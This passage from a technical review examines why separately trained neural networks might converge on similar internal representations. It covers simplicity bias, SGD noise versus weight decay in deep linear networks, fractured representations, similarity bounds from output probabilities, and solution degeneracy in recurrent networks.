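| Are all seven inputs on? | 17.5 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Is the first input on? | 21 | 1 | 1 | 0.14 |
| Is an odd number on? | 91 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A function that outputs its first input has the maximum possible complexity when measured by entropy or critical sample ratio, the same as a function that outputs whether an odd number of inputs are on. It is much simpler than that function when measured by Lempel–Ziv complexity or sensitivity. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that their measures correlated across the functions produced by random networks, so the choice of measure may matter little on average, though it can matter a great deal for a particular function. They leave open which measure best captures the regularities of real data.

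Learning speed poses a similar problem. If "simple" just means "learned early", then networks learn simple things first by definition. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, avoids this by assessing a mapping's complexity separately from how fast a network learns it, and reports as an empirical result that networks learn simpler mappings faster.

Mingard and colleagues provide the clearest example of a prediction that could have failed. They estimated the preferences of untrained networks, then used them to predict what trained networks would learn. If a function $f$ gives the wrong answer for a share $\varepsilon(f)$ of all inputs, its chance of fitting $m$ training examples is about $(1-\varepsilon(f))^m$. The probability that a trained network computes it should therefore be roughly proportional to

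$$P(f)\,\big(1-\varepsilon(f)\big)^m .$$

Suppose the correct function is ten units more complex than a simpler one that is wrong for 10% of inputs. If each unit of complexity halves the probability that random weights produce a function, they produce the simpler function 1,024 times as often. The simpler function has a 1 in 848 chance of fitting 64 training examples, so the two functions are about equally likely after that many. Its chance of fitting 100 examples is 1 in 38,000, which makes the correct function 37 times as likely as the simpler one.

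Mingard and colleagues grouped functions by complexity and found that this calculation predicted the main trends for several target functions, for different amounts of data, and for both strongly and weakly biased networks. The worked example also shows why data and simplicity are hard to separate as causes of convergence. Networks may agree on a simple but wrong function when they have little data, and on the correct one when they have more.

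The prediction is about functions, but the convergence hypothesis is about representations. Huh's expanded layers could be used to test that hypothesis, because they change the bias without changing the possible functions. Huh measured rank and accuracy, but not how similar separately trained networks were. One could train expanded and ordinary networks from many seeds, measure the similarity of representations within each group, and compare the two groups after correcting for chance. If the expanded networks had lower rank but were no more alike than the ordinary ones, low-rank bias would be a poor explanation for shared representations.

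## Networks with the same function and different internals: deep linear networks and SGD

A bias toward some functions over others can make networks' outputs agree, but networks can compute the same function in many different ways internally. The simplest example is a two-layer linear network. It multiplies an input $x$ by a matrix $W_1$ to get the hidden representation $h = W_1x$, then multiplies $h$ by $W_2$ to get the output, so the function it computes depends only on the product $W_2W_1$.

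Suppose a two-layer linear network must multiply the first of its two inputs by 4 and copy the second. The product of its weight matrices must then be the diagonal matrix diag(4, 1). A balanced network can multiply the first input by 2 in each layer, while a lopsided one can copy both inputs in the first layer and multiply the first input by 4 in the second.

| Network | $W_1$ | $W_2$ | Hidden kernel for inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) | Sum of squared weights |
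|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | diag(2, 1) | diag(2, 1) | diag(4, 1) | 10 |
| Lopsided | diag(1, 1) | diag(4, 1) | diag(1, 1) | 19 |

If the data also include (−1, 0) and (0, −1), so that the inputs average to zero, the CKA between the two hidden layers is 5/√34, or about 0.86. More extreme choices lower it further.

The next layer can undo any invertible change to the hidden layer. This would still be true if we tested the network on more inputs or gave it more outputs to compute, so more tasks alone cannot determine the kernel.

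### Constraints that fix the hidden kernel

In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) derived all the solutions a two-layer linear network can have for any training data, provided the hidden layer is wide enough. They then worked out which further requirements determine the hidden kernel. In the table, $X$ contains the training inputs and $\lVert\cdot\rVert^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

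| Requirement besides fitting the data | Quantity minimised | Hidden kernel |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | Almost unrestricted |
| Small overall function | $\lVert W_2W_1\rVert^2$ | Almost unrestricted |
| Small hidden activations and second-layer weights | $\lVert W_1X\rVert^2+\lVert W_2\rVert^2$ | Unique |
| Small weights in both layers | $\lVert W_1\rVert^2+\lVert W_2\rVert^2$ | Unique |

To illustrate how little the first two requirements restrict the kernel, Braun and colleagues found a solution whose hidden representations form the shape of an elephant when plotted. The network still performed its task of placing items in a hierarchy. Under the other two requirements, the representations can be rotated or reflected, but the kernel depends only on the training data.

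Robustness to noise could impose some of these requirements. In the example above, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each input raises the expected squared error by 0.17 in both networks, because the effect of input noise depends only on the function the whole network computes. Adding the same amount of noise to each weight raises the error by about 0.10 in the balanced network and 0.19 in the lopsided one. Braun and colleagues prove that robustness to weight noise selects solutions with small activations and small second-layer weights, and therefore a unique kernel. Good performance on new data does not select a unique kernel, because networks with the same outputs make the same errors.

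Conversely, two networks can have identical hidden layers but compute different functions if their second layers differ. When Braun and colleagues used linear regression to predict one network's hidden activations from another's, the fit depended more on the kinds of solution the networks had than on whether they computed the same function. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that two networks compute the same function.

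### How training noise selects a solution

Most neural networks are trained with some form of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly uses a small batch of examples to estimate how the weights should change, then takes a small step in that direction. Ziyin and Chuang (2025) argue in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* that, because these steps are random and finite in size, SGD can lead networks to one shared representation even when many solutions fit the data equally well.

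They study an embedded deep linear network, a stack of trainable linear layers between two fixed matrices:

$$f(x) = M^{O}\, W_D \cdots W_2 W_1\, M^{I} x .$$

The fixed matrices $M^I$ and $M^O$ stand for the rest of a larger network. Two such networks may have different fixed matrices, depths and widths. They may also receive different views of the data, which is a simplified version of the case where one network receives photographs and the other receives their captions. Each view is an invertible linear transformation $Z$ of the same underlying inputs. Both networks train on the same correct outputs, which are a linear function of the inputs plus random noise.

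Nearly all the solutions with the lowest possible error lack a shared representation. For any invertible matrix $T$, replacing $W_i$ with $T^{-1}W_i$ and $W_{i+1}$ with $W_{i+1}T$ leaves the function unchanged but usually changes the kernel of the layer between them. In the two-input example, $T$ has four free numbers. Only rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling preserve the shape of every kernel, and these have only two free numbers, so a solution picked at random would almost never match a given kernel.

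To see why SGD might favour the rare matching solutions, consider a network that already fits the data as well as possible. The average gradient is zero, but the gradient for an individual example usually is not, because its label contains noise. SGD therefore keeps moving the weights. To a first approximation, SGD with step size $\eta$ behaves like a smooth, noiseless process that minimises

$$F = \mathbb{E}[\ell] + \frac{\eta}{4}\,\mathbb{E}\lVert\nabla\ell\rVert^2 ,$$

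where $\ell$ is the loss on a batch and $\nabla\ell$ is its gradient. The second term favours solutions at which the gradients fluctuate less. Ziyin and Chuang call its effect an entropic force, by analogy with forces in physics that arise from random motion. When many solutions have the same loss, even a weak force of this kind can decide between them.

For a two-layer network with $N$ outputs, batches of one example and label noise of variance $\sigma^2$ on each output, the squared gradient at a perfect fit is

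$$\mathbb{E}\lVert\nabla\ell\rVert^2 = 4\sigma^2\Big(\mathbb{E}\lVert x\rVert^2\,\lVert W_2\rVert^2 + N\,\mathbb{E}\lVert W_1x\rVert^2\Big).$$

The first layer's gradient grows with the second-layer weights, and the second layer's gradient grows with the hidden activations. For the four inputs above, the formula gives $40\sigma^2$ for the balanced network and $76\sigma^2$ for the lopsided one. Multiplying the lopsided network's first hidden unit by $r$ and dividing its outgoing weight by $r$ changes that unit's contribution from 16 + 1 to $16/r^2 + r^2$. This sum is smallest at $r = 2$, which produces the balanced network.

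The proof generalises this step. It transforms two neighbouring layers in opposite ways, so that the function stays the same, and finds the point at which their gradients balance. Applying this to all such transformations gives a matrix equation, which together with the required function determines the layers up to rotation and scale. The resulting representation does not depend on the fixed matrices or the view of the data, so every hidden layer of one network has the same kernel as every hidden layer of the other, up to a constant factor. The theorem requires only that the trainable layers are wide enough to compute the function.

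The two-layer formula also connects this result to that of Braun and colleagues because, apart from a constant, it equals the extra error caused by equal amounts of noise in all the weights. With this kind of label noise, SGD therefore selects the kernel that makes the network most robust to weight noise.

### Weight decay and a change of units

Weight decay penalises the sum of squared weights, and researchers often describe it as a way to favour simple solutions. In the example with four inputs, it selects the balanced network, as SGD noise does. Weight decay and SGD noise select different solutions when networks receive different views of the data.

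Suppose the second input is an object's weight, which one network receives in pounds and another in ounces, so the second network receives a number 16 times as large. For both to produce the same outputs as before, the network that receives ounces must compute diag(4, 1/16). Its solution with the smallest sum of squared weights uses diag(2, 1/4) for each layer.

| What selects the solution | Kernel shape with pounds | Kernel shape with ounces | CKA |
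|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | diag(4, 1) | diag(4, 16) | 0.47 |
| SGD noise | diag(4, 1) | diag(4, 1) | 1 |

The difference arises because weight decay acts on the numbers in $W_1$, which depend on the units of the input, while SGD noise depends on the activations $W_1x$, which stay the same if the first layer compensates for the change of units. The ounces network could also have used a hidden kernel with the shape diag(4, 1), but then its squared weights would have added up to at least 8.9 instead of 8.1. Each network can therefore have the simplest solution for its own inputs, as measured by weight size, even though their representations differ.

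Weight decay does make networks trained from different seeds learn the same hidden kernels when the data are identical. Braun and colleagues' result implies this for two layers, since the kernel with the smallest weights is unique. *Neural Thermodynamics* (Ziyin, Xu and Chuang, 2025) derives the corresponding solution for deeper linear networks, which leaves only rotations, reflections and matching sign changes free, none of which affect the kernels. Corresponding layers of two seeds therefore match, but different layers generally do not. In a four-layer network computing diag(4, 1), the three hidden kernels would be diag(2, 1), diag(4, 1) and diag(8, 1).

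The claim that weight decay breaks the shared representation is therefore about different views and different layers, not about seeds alone. Real training often combines weight decay with noisy steps, and Ziyin and colleagues show that this leads to a compromise between balancing the weights of neighbouring layers and balancing their gradients.

Ziyin and Chuang conclude that none of the three causes proposed by Huh and colleagues explains their result. The networks do not need multiple tasks, and all the competing solutions have the same capacity and compute the same function, so they are equally simple. The simplicity argument is right if simplicity is a property of functions, as in the work on preferences for functions with short descriptions. But Huh and colleagues also count implicit preferences that arise during training as simplicity bias, and a preference for small gradients could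 be one of these.

The theorem predicts a perfect match at any sufficient width, so the mechanism cannot by itself explain why similarity would keep rising as networks grow beyond that width.

### Other ways to lose the shared representation

The theorem requires noisy labels. Without noise, a network that fits every example has a gradient of zero on every example, so the second term in the formula for $F$ is zero for all perfect solutions. The noise must also be independent of the input. This assumption fails for language models because uncertainty about the next word depends heavily on the context. Ziyin and Chuang note that a perfect match no longer follows in this case.

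SGD also has to take steps of finite size. With infinitely small steps and no weight decay, training preserves $W_2^{\mathsf T}W_2 - W_1W_1^{\mathsf T}$, which measures the imbalance between the layers. The imbalance is zero for the balanced network and diag(15, 0) for the lopsided one, so a network that starts with the lopsided imbalance can never become balanced. Two networks with different initial weights can therefore reach the same function with different kernels. But if all the initial weights are close to zero, the imbalance is small too, and the networks end up close to the solution that weight decay would select.

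Changing the output units has a different effect from changing the input units. If a network had to report its second output in ounces instead of pounds, the noise in that output would also become 16 times as large, and SGD noise would select a hidden kernel with the shape diag(4, 256), whose CKA with the original kernel would be 0.26. Ziyin and Chuang derive this effect for general transformations of the labels, but report that no experiment has yet confirmed it. The effect suggests that networks trained towards different targets may have different representations even when one set of targets can be converted exactly into the other.

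The match can also fail if training stops at a saddle point, where the network has learned only part of the function, or if each dataset contains features that the other lacks. The shared solution may also lie where the loss curves sharply. If SGD's steps are too large, it cannot stay there and converges instead to a flatter solution that the networks may not share.

### From linear networks to nonlinear ones

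In a ReLU network, inserting an arbitrary invertible matrix between two layers would change the function. One can still reorder the units, or multiply a unit's incoming weights by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number. Braun and colleagues also added units with no outgoing weights, and duplicated units while halving their outgoing weights. None of these changes affects the outputs, but some can change the hidden kernel substantially.

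They tested the consequences in two-layer ReLU networks with 1,024 hidden units, trained to recognise handwritten digits. Adding noise to the weights harmed most of the altered networks faster than the originals, as the linear theory predicts. The networks with duplicated units were more robust than the other enlarged networks because the noise partly averaged out. They also rearranged the activations for 1,024 training images into a picture of two elephants without changing any predicted digit in the training set. The internal representations of nonlinear networks can therefore still vary substantially, although ordinary training would be very unlikely to produce this arrangement.

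Ziyin and colleagues tested their theory with pairs of six-layer networks trained on handwritten digits. One network in each pair received images scrambled by a random matrix. After training, every layer of one network closely matched every layer of the other, in both linear and tanh networks. Tanh units are nearly linear for small inputs, so the tanh networks depart only mildly from the theory. The similarity score used inner products without first subtracting averages, so activity common to all the images could have raised it.

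Ziyin and colleagues also trained pairs of two-layer ReLU networks to imitate another network, again giving the two networks in each pair different views of the inputs. The hidden layers matched when weight decay was weak but not when it was strong. This happened both with SGD and with Adam, a common variant that adjusts the step size for each weight. These experiments support the prediction about weight decay beyond linear networks, at least for small networks and artificial data.

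They also found positive CKA between vision transformers of different sizes, but this is much weaker evidence. They used only 300 images, and with that few, random vectors of width 768, the width of the smallest model, would have a CKA of about 0.72, so the scores need calibration. All the models had also trained on ImageNet, so shared data could explain any similarity above chance.

One part of the linear theory applies directly to transformers. An attention layer compares tokens using the product of its key and query weight matrices. As in a linear network, transforming one matrix can cancel an invertible transformation of the other, which leaves the product unchanged. The theory therefore predicts a balance between the gradients of these matrices even though the rest of the network is nonlinear. It does not imply that whole transformers match perfectly, because the proof of a perfect match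 also requires a linear task and noise that is independent of the input.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares nonlinear networks that compute the same function but were produced in very different ways. Each network draws one picture by taking a pixel's position and distance from the centre and outputting the pixel's colour. The picture therefore shows the network's entire behaviour, and the activity of each hidden unit can be displayed as a picture too.

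The original networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing which ones should have offspring. Each picture was drawn by a network, and an evolutionary algorithm mutated the networks and gradually added units and connections. One of the pictures was a skull. Kumar and colleagues converted its network into an equivalent one with regular layers. They then used SGD to train another network of the same design from random weights until it drew practically the same skull.

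The two networks' hidden units looked very different. In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted, and separate units corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the SGD network, the hidden units showed irregular patches, and symmetry appeared only at the output. Changing one weight in the evolved network could open the mouth or close an eye, while changing one in the SGD network distorted the picture with no clear pattern.

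Kumar and colleagues call the SGD network's representation fractured, because separate parts of the network encode the same regularity, and entangled, because features that should be independent affect one another. They hypothesise that ordinary training tends to produce such representations, and that these make networks worse at generalising, creating new things and continuing to learn.

The SGD network might contain the same orderly features as the evolved network in a rotated form, in which case only its individual units would look disordered. To check this, Kumar and colleagues also examined the directions in which the activations varied most, and changed many weights together in random directions. Again, only the evolved network produced meaningful variations of the skull. They found similar differences with two other pictures, and SGD also produced fractured representations in networks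 that used only ReLU units.

The comparison is good evidence that networks with different internal structures can produce the same outputs. It is weaker evidence against convergence among networks trained in the usual way, because an SGD network trained from another seed might be fractured in a similar way, and comparing an SGD network with the evolved one would not show this. Kumar and colleagues also relied mainly on visual inspection, so their results are hard to compare with CKA or nearest-neighbour scores.

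The cause of the difference is also uncertain. Breeding repeatedly mutates a network and keeps the offspring that people like, so it might favour robustness to weight changes, which determines the kernel in linear networks. But Kumar and colleagues cite earlier work that used the same evolutionary algorithm to reproduce Picbreeder images as fixed targets, which produced networks with many more units and connections than the originals. They therefore suspect that the open-ended search matters more than the algorithm. Symmetry appeared in the skull's ancestors long before the skull itself, so later changes could build on it.

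Broader training might also repair the fractures. A network that has to draw only one skull can encode its two sides separately, but one that has to draw trillions of skulls might learn that skulls are symmetric. Kumar and colleagues raise this possibility, which would fit the multitask hypothesis, but they did not test it. They also consider that more examples might instead reduce the error while adding fractures.

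Their evidence from language models is less direct. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in three out of three trials, but failed all three when the same numbers referred to chickens, ducks and geese, which suggests that it used different procedures for different objects. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake, which could mean either that it now used one procedure or that separate procedures now gave the right answers. Behaviour alone cannot distinguish these cases, just as looking at the finished picture of the skull cannot tell us how a network draws it.

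Intervening on hidden units can reveal differences between networks with the same outputs. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) argues that fractured representations can be equivalent under ordinary observations but disagree under interventions. For example, adding 1 to the first hidden unit raises the output by 2 in the balanced linear network and by 4 in the lopsided one. Two networks that had to respond alike to such interventions, as well as to ordinary inputs, could differ much less internally.

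### Almost the same probabilities

Language models and image classifiers produce probabilities, and these constrain the last layer more tightly than a choice of answer does. Such a model usually computes a vector $f(x)$ for the input and has a vector $g(y)$ for each possible output $y$, with

$$p(y\mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y')\big)} .$$

Earlier researchers had proved that if two such models give exactly the same probabilities for every input, and the vectors vary in every available direction, then the models' representations $f$ are related by an invertible linear transformation. A linear stitching layer could then translate between the models perfectly.

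Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that the KL divergence between two models' probabilities can be arbitrarily small even when no linear transformation comes close to matching their representations.

The reason is that the KL divergence gives little weight to unlikely outputs. Suppose one classifier gives an image probabilities of 0.999 for "cat", 0.00099 for "dog" and 0.00001 for "ship", and another swaps the last two. The divergence between them is only 0.0045, even though one assigns "dog" 99 times the probability of "ship" and the other does the reverse. If "cat" had a probability of 0.9 and the other two were in the same ratio, the divergence would be 0.45. When two classifiers are confident in the same top answer, the divergence between them can therefore be small even if they disagree greatly about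 the alternatives, which help determine where an input lies in the representation.

Nielsen and colleagues constructed pairs of models whose label clusters were arranged differently. They then lengthened the output vectors to make both models more confident, without changing the representations. The divergence between the two models fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the average canonical correlation between their representations never rose above 0.001. By the same construction, two classifiers can come arbitrarily close to a perfect training loss without having similar representations.

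They looked for this effect in networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different seeds, with a two-dimensional final representation. Two networks had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but an average canonical correlation of only 0.55. The truck cluster lay between cars and ships in one network and between cars and horses in the other. This pair shows that networks with similar performance can have dissimilar representations. It doesn't show that networks with almost identical output probabilities can, because the KL divergence between the two networks' outputs was about 1.1.

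Such differences are also unusually likely in two dimensions. Ten clusters around a circle must have an order, and the order can vary between seeds. In nine dimensions, ten clusters can all be equally far apart, and a rotation or reflection can turn any arrangement of the labels into any other. But language models usually have far more possible tokens than dimensions, so the clusters for their tokens generally can't all be equally far apart.

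Nielsen and colleagues propose another measure of the distance between probabilities, which compares their logarithms and so takes unlikely outputs into account. A small distance does guarantee similar representations. If the distance is $\varepsilon$ and the representations have $M$ dimensions, their dissimilarity is at most $2M\varepsilon$, on a scale where 1 means no similarity. The guarantee is therefore informative only if $\varepsilon$ is below 0.25 for two dimensions and below 0.0005 for 1,000, whereas the two CIFAR-10 networks were about 1.55 apart.

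A follow-up, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026), shows that the KL divergence can provide a guarantee too, if every output has a probability of at least $\tau$. The bound on dissimilarity is proportional to

$$\frac{|\log\tau|}{\sqrt{\tau}}\,\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}} .$$

The factor in front of $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ is about 46 if $\tau$ is 0.01 and about 13,800 if $\tau$ is one in a million. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens must give at least one of them a probability of 1 in 50,000 or less, and usually gives most of them a far lower one. The reconvergence that Fehlauer and colleagues found in the outputs of larger Pythia models therefore does not guarantee that their representations reconverged.

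Similar outputs and similar representations may still go together in practice. Nielsen and colleagues trained networks to classify points in a plane, using 20 seeds at each of five widths from 16 to 256, and kept those with over 90% accuracy. Wider networks were more similar to one another in both their output probabilities, under the new measure, and their representations. Every network's final representation had two dimensions, so the scores could not have risen just because the representations had more dimensions. This is better evidence that width affects representations than an uncorrected rise in CKA, but it comes from a very simple task and does not separate capacity from simplicity bias.

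## Separating task difficulty, size and regularisation: 3,400 recurrent networks

Most of the experiments so far vary one possible cause, and each uses its own tasks and measure of similarity, so their results are hard to compare. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2025) varied task difficulty, strength of feature learning, network width and regularisation within one framework. They trained 3,400 networks, 50 from different seeds in each of 68 conditions.

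These were simple recurrent networks, whose hidden state $h_t$ depends on the previous state and the current input $x_t$:

$$h_t = \tanh(W_h h_{t-1} + W_x x_t + b) .$$

Each network trained until its error reached a low threshold set for its task, so differences in performance should explain little of the variation within a condition.

### Four tasks and three kinds of variation

| Task | What the network must do | Usual solution | Harder version |
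|---|---|---|---|
| Flip-flop | Remember the latest nonzero signal on each channel | A stable state for each combination of signals | More channels |
| Delayed discrimination | Report which of two pulses was larger | A stable state for each size of the first pulse | More channels or a longer delay |
| Sine wave generation | Produce a wave at a requested frequency | A repeating cycle for each frequency | More channels |
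| Path integration | Track position from speed and direction | A sheet of stable states that acts as a map | Three dimensions instead of two |

The team also made tasks harder by adding a second objective, so the network had to track more information. In an earlier version of the paper, Huang, Singh and Rajan (2024) measured difficulty by the entropy of the inputs and outputs. A flip-flop channel whose two output values are equally common has an entropy of one bit, so three such channels have three bits.

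Solution degeneracy is the variation among networks that solve the same task. To measure it in behaviour, the team tested the networks on sequences twice as long as those in training and calculated how much the errors varied between networks.

For neural dynamics, meaning how the hidden state changes over time, they used Dynamical Similarity Analysis. This method fits each network with a matrix $A$ that predicts the next state from recent ones, then calculates

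$$d = \min_{Q}\, \lVert A_1 - QA_2Q^{-1} \rVert_F ,$$

where $Q$ can be any rotation or reflection. For weights, they found the distance between two networks' recurrent weight matrices after reordering the neurons of one to match the other as closely as possible. Degeneracy in dynamics or weights is the average distance over all pairs of networks in a condition.

None of these is a measure of representational similarity. A network with three flip-flop channels typically stores its eight possible memories at the corners of a cube. Suppose another network stores them at the corners of the elongated box described earlier. Between signals, both networks hold their state, so $A$ is the identity matrix for both and the distance between their dynamics is zero, although their CKA is 0.59.

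### What each factor changed

| Factor increased | Behaviour | Dynamics | Weights | Closest hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task difficulty | More alike | More alike | Less alike | Multitask scaling |
| Feature learning | Less alike | More alike | Less alike | None |
| Width | More alike | More alike | More alike | Capacity |
| Low-rank or sparsity penalty | More alike | More alike | More alike | Simplicity bias |

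Huang and colleagues plot the sizes of these effects, but their summary marks every effect with the same three arrows, so it does not rank the factors. To estimate measurement noise, they split each network's activity into two halves and compared them. These distances averaged about a tenth of those between networks, so the differences in dynamics are real. However, the scale of the distances depends on the analysis settings, so comparing versions of one task is safer than comparing different tasks.

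The effects on dynamics and weights also appeared in networks that learned to predict a chaotic system with 16, 24 or 32 variables. In a preliminary test with another architecture, the gated recurrent unit (GRU), harder versions of the sine wave task had the same effects.

Representations did not follow the same pattern. Their similarity, measured with a form of canonical correlation analysis, did not change consistently with the four factors. Huang and colleagues argue that recurrent networks compute through their dynamics, so networks that do the same computation can have different representations. That is a good reason to study dynamics, but the study provides only indirect evidence about the three hypotheses, which concern representations.

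### Why weights can diverge while dynamics converge

A linear memory shows how this is possible. Suppose a network of 64 neurons stores $K$ numbers by preserving its activity along $K$ perpendicular directions and erasing it along all others. Two such networks with different random directions have identical dynamics up to a rotation, but the squared distance between their weight matrices averages

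$$2K\left(1-\frac{K}{64}\right).$$

The distance is therefore about 1.4 if the networks store one number and 2.4 if they store three. Reordering the neurons widens the contrast, because sorting can nearly align one direction from each network, but no single order aligns three directions as closely.

In an article about the study, Huang and Rajan (2026) suggest two reasons for the divergence. Harder tasks may need solutions that involve more dimensions of weight space, which leaves the solutions further apart. They also produce stronger feature learning, which moves the weights further from their random starting points.

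The second reason complicates the evidence for the multitask hypothesis. To vary feature learning directly, the team divided the network's output by a factor $\gamma$, so neurons had to change more to produce the same answer when $\gamma$ was larger. Raising $\gamma$ made the networks' dynamics more alike, even though the task and the set of networks that could solve it stayed the same. Harder tasks may therefore make networks more alike partly by changing how they learn, not only by ruling out solutions. Varying difficulty while keeping feature learning constant would separate the two effects.

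Stronger feature learning also made behaviour on long sequences more variable. Huang and colleagues suspect that the networks overfitted the training sequences. The average error also rose in three of the four tasks, so part of the wider spread may just reflect larger errors.

Making a task harder also differs from adding tasks. Extra channels come closest to adding tasks, since each is an independent copy of the original problem, but they change the inputs as well as the required answers. A longer delay does not add a task. The networks in each condition all learned the same task, whereas the city experiment compared networks with no task in common.

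### Width without lazier training

Wider networks can drift towards lazy training, so a simple comparison of widths mixes two causes. Huang and colleagues used the maximal update parametrisation described earlier and kept $\gamma$ at 1 for every width. To check that this worked, they compared the neural tangent kernel before training, $K_0$, with the kernel after training, $K_T$:

$$\mathrm{KA} = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(K_TK_0)}{\lVert K_T\rVert_F\,\lVert K_0\rVert_F} .$$

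A lower value means the kernel changed more, which indicates stronger feature learning. The average differed by less than 0.1 between widths on every task except delayed discrimination, where wider networks were slightly lazier. Lazier training normally makes dynamics less alike, but the wider networks' dynamics were more alike on this task too, so the imperfect control cannot explain the result.

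With the standard parametrisation, wider networks were again more alike on most tasks, but on the three-channel flip-flop the widest ones trained much more lazily and their dynamics became less alike. Without the control, researchers could have concluded that capacity prevents convergence.

The result supports the capacity hypothesis's prediction, at least for dynamics, but not necessarily its explanation. Each comparison used networks of the same design, and the averaging account also predicts that wide networks of the same design will agree across seeds.

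The evidence about weights is weaker because the effect of width on the distance between weight matrices depends on how that distance is normalised. Two unrelated $n \times n$ matrices whose entries have variance $1/n$ are about $\sqrt{2n}$ apart, so the distance rises with width. If it is divided by the number of entries, it falls with width instead. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no obvious way to normalise a similar measure across different sizes.

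### Penalties and the choice of solution

To vary regularisation, the team added to the task loss either the sum of the recurrent matrix's singular values, which favours low rank, or the sum of the absolute weights, which favours sparsity. Both penalties made networks more alike at all three levels. Some of the increase in weight similarity is automatic, since a penalty that halved every weight would halve the distances between networks without making their weight patterns more similar.

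Imposing a penalty tests whether a shared bias towards simple solutions can make networks converge on similar representations, but not whether networks have that bias without the penalty or whether the bias grows with network size.

*Efficiency and Robustness Partition the Solution Space for Memory in Recurrent Networks* (Qian and Pehlevan, 2026) shows how much the networks' solution depends on which preference they share. Its main example is a linear recurrent network that receives a brief signal and must reproduce it after a delay $\tau$. Many networks can do this, and Qian and Pehlevan asked which ones minimise the size of the weights, the total activity or the sensitivity to noise.

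The solution with the smallest weights has a rank-one recurrent matrix, which holds the signal along a single persistent direction. Gradient descent from small initial weights finds nearly the same solution. Keeping activity low favours a solution in which the signal passes along a chain of many directions and grows until it reaches the output at the right moment. This requires large weights and a high-rank matrix.

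With a fixed readout of length one, a single persistent direction needs a total activity of at least $e\tau$, or about $2.7\tau$. A chain of $N$ neurons can bring it down to about $\pi\tau/N$, which is $0.03\tau$ for 100 neurons. The cost is greater sensitivity to noise. Let $x(t)$ be the activity produced by a signal of size one, and let $q(\tau-t)$ measure how much a small disturbance at time $t$ would change the answer. Their inner product stays at 1 throughout the delay, so if $E_x$ and $E_q$ are their squared lengths added up over time, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

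$$E_xE_q \ge \tau^2 .$$

The chain's noise sensitivity must therefore be at least $32\tau$, compared with $\tau$ for the persistent solution at its lowest activity. Small weights, low activity and robustness largely favour the same solutions in the feedforward linear networks that Braun and colleagues studied, but they can favour different solutions in recurrent networks.

Nonlinear networks showed a similar trade-off. Those with a strong weight penalty stored a two-valued signal in two stable states, while those with a strong activity penalty used brief, precisely timed trajectories and were more sensitive to noise. Networks trained with the same penalty may therefore become more alike while diverging from networks trained with a different one.

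The efficient linear networks also show a weakness in similarity measures that emphasise variance. Most of the variance in their activity lay along a few directions, even when the weights had high rank, but other directions often had the most influence on the output. Two such networks could therefore have a high CKA while differing in the activity that determines their answers.

Both penalties in the 3,400-network study act on weights and push roughly in the direction that training already favours. A penalty on neural activity would be a more demanding test. If it also made networks from different seeds more alike, the cause would be that they were trained with the same bias, even if that bias wasn't towards low rank or small weights.

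### Several solutions to one task

The average distance between networks can also fall either because fewer solutions work or because more networks find the same one. Suppose 50 networks use two solutions that are a distance of 1 apart. If 25 networks use each solution, the average distance between networks is 0.51. If 45 use one and five use the other, the average falls to 0.18, although both solutions still work.

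In *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021) trained 400 simple recurrent networks on each of three tasks. One task was to reproduce the interval between two pulses. Some networks followed the same path of activity in both halves of the task, while others used separate paths. The team summarised each network's dynamics as a graph, and four types of graph covered 93% of the networks.

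In delayed discrimination, some networks held the first pulse in nearly stable states, while others with the same design and training settings held it in repeating cycles. These differences often showed in behaviour only when the team tested longer delays or larger pulses than those in training. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* also reported in 2026 that one task and one loss could produce several internal structures, although some features persisted across most runs.

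The mix of solutions varied with architecture. The most common solution to the interval task among GRU networks never appeared among the 400 simple recurrent networks, while other solutions appeared in every architecture tested. On another task, in which the network had to add up one of two inputs depending on context, Turner and colleagues found that solutions differed only in degree.

They conjecture that tasks leave networks more freedom when they require an informative output only at the end of a trial. Delayed discrimination requires one only at the end, whereas the other three tasks in the larger study require one throughout. If they are right, how often a task requires an informative output may matter as much as its difficulty.

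### A fully crossed experiment in larger models

Huang and colleagues varied one factor at a time, which cannot show whether the effect of one factor depends on another. Suppose similarity is 0.8 for large networks trained on many tasks and 0.5 for every other combination of size and number of tasks. An experimenter who started with small networks trained on few tasks and changed either factor alone would find no effect. In the example of eight objects, the effect of extra capacity depended on the number of tasks, which is a reason to expect such interactions.

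A fully crossed experiment would train networks in every combination of breadth, size and bias. Three levels of each give 27 conditions.

| Factor | Possible levels | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth | One, four or 16 independent tasks | The same inputs throughout, plus groups trained on redundant tasks |
| Size | 14, 70 or 410 million parameters | One basic design, with feature learning held constant and checked |
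| Bias | No, few or many extra linear layers | The same possible functions, with simplicity measured directly |

These sizes match three of the Pythia models. Five seeds per condition would require 135 networks. If computation per example is proportional to the number of parameters, training them all on equal amounts of data would take about as much computation as 54 runs of the largest model. The extra linear layers are those that Huh used to lower rank. An experimenter can multiply them together after training, so the finished networks are the same size, though the extra computation during training must be counted.

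Ordinary next-word prediction would not work as the narrow condition because it already combines many tasks. The inputs could be texts generated from known variables, each labelled with the answers for every task. All the networks would train on the same texts, but each would learn only its assigned answers. Some comparisons should use networks with no task in common. A second set of networks should train on separate texts to show how much similarity depends on shared examples.

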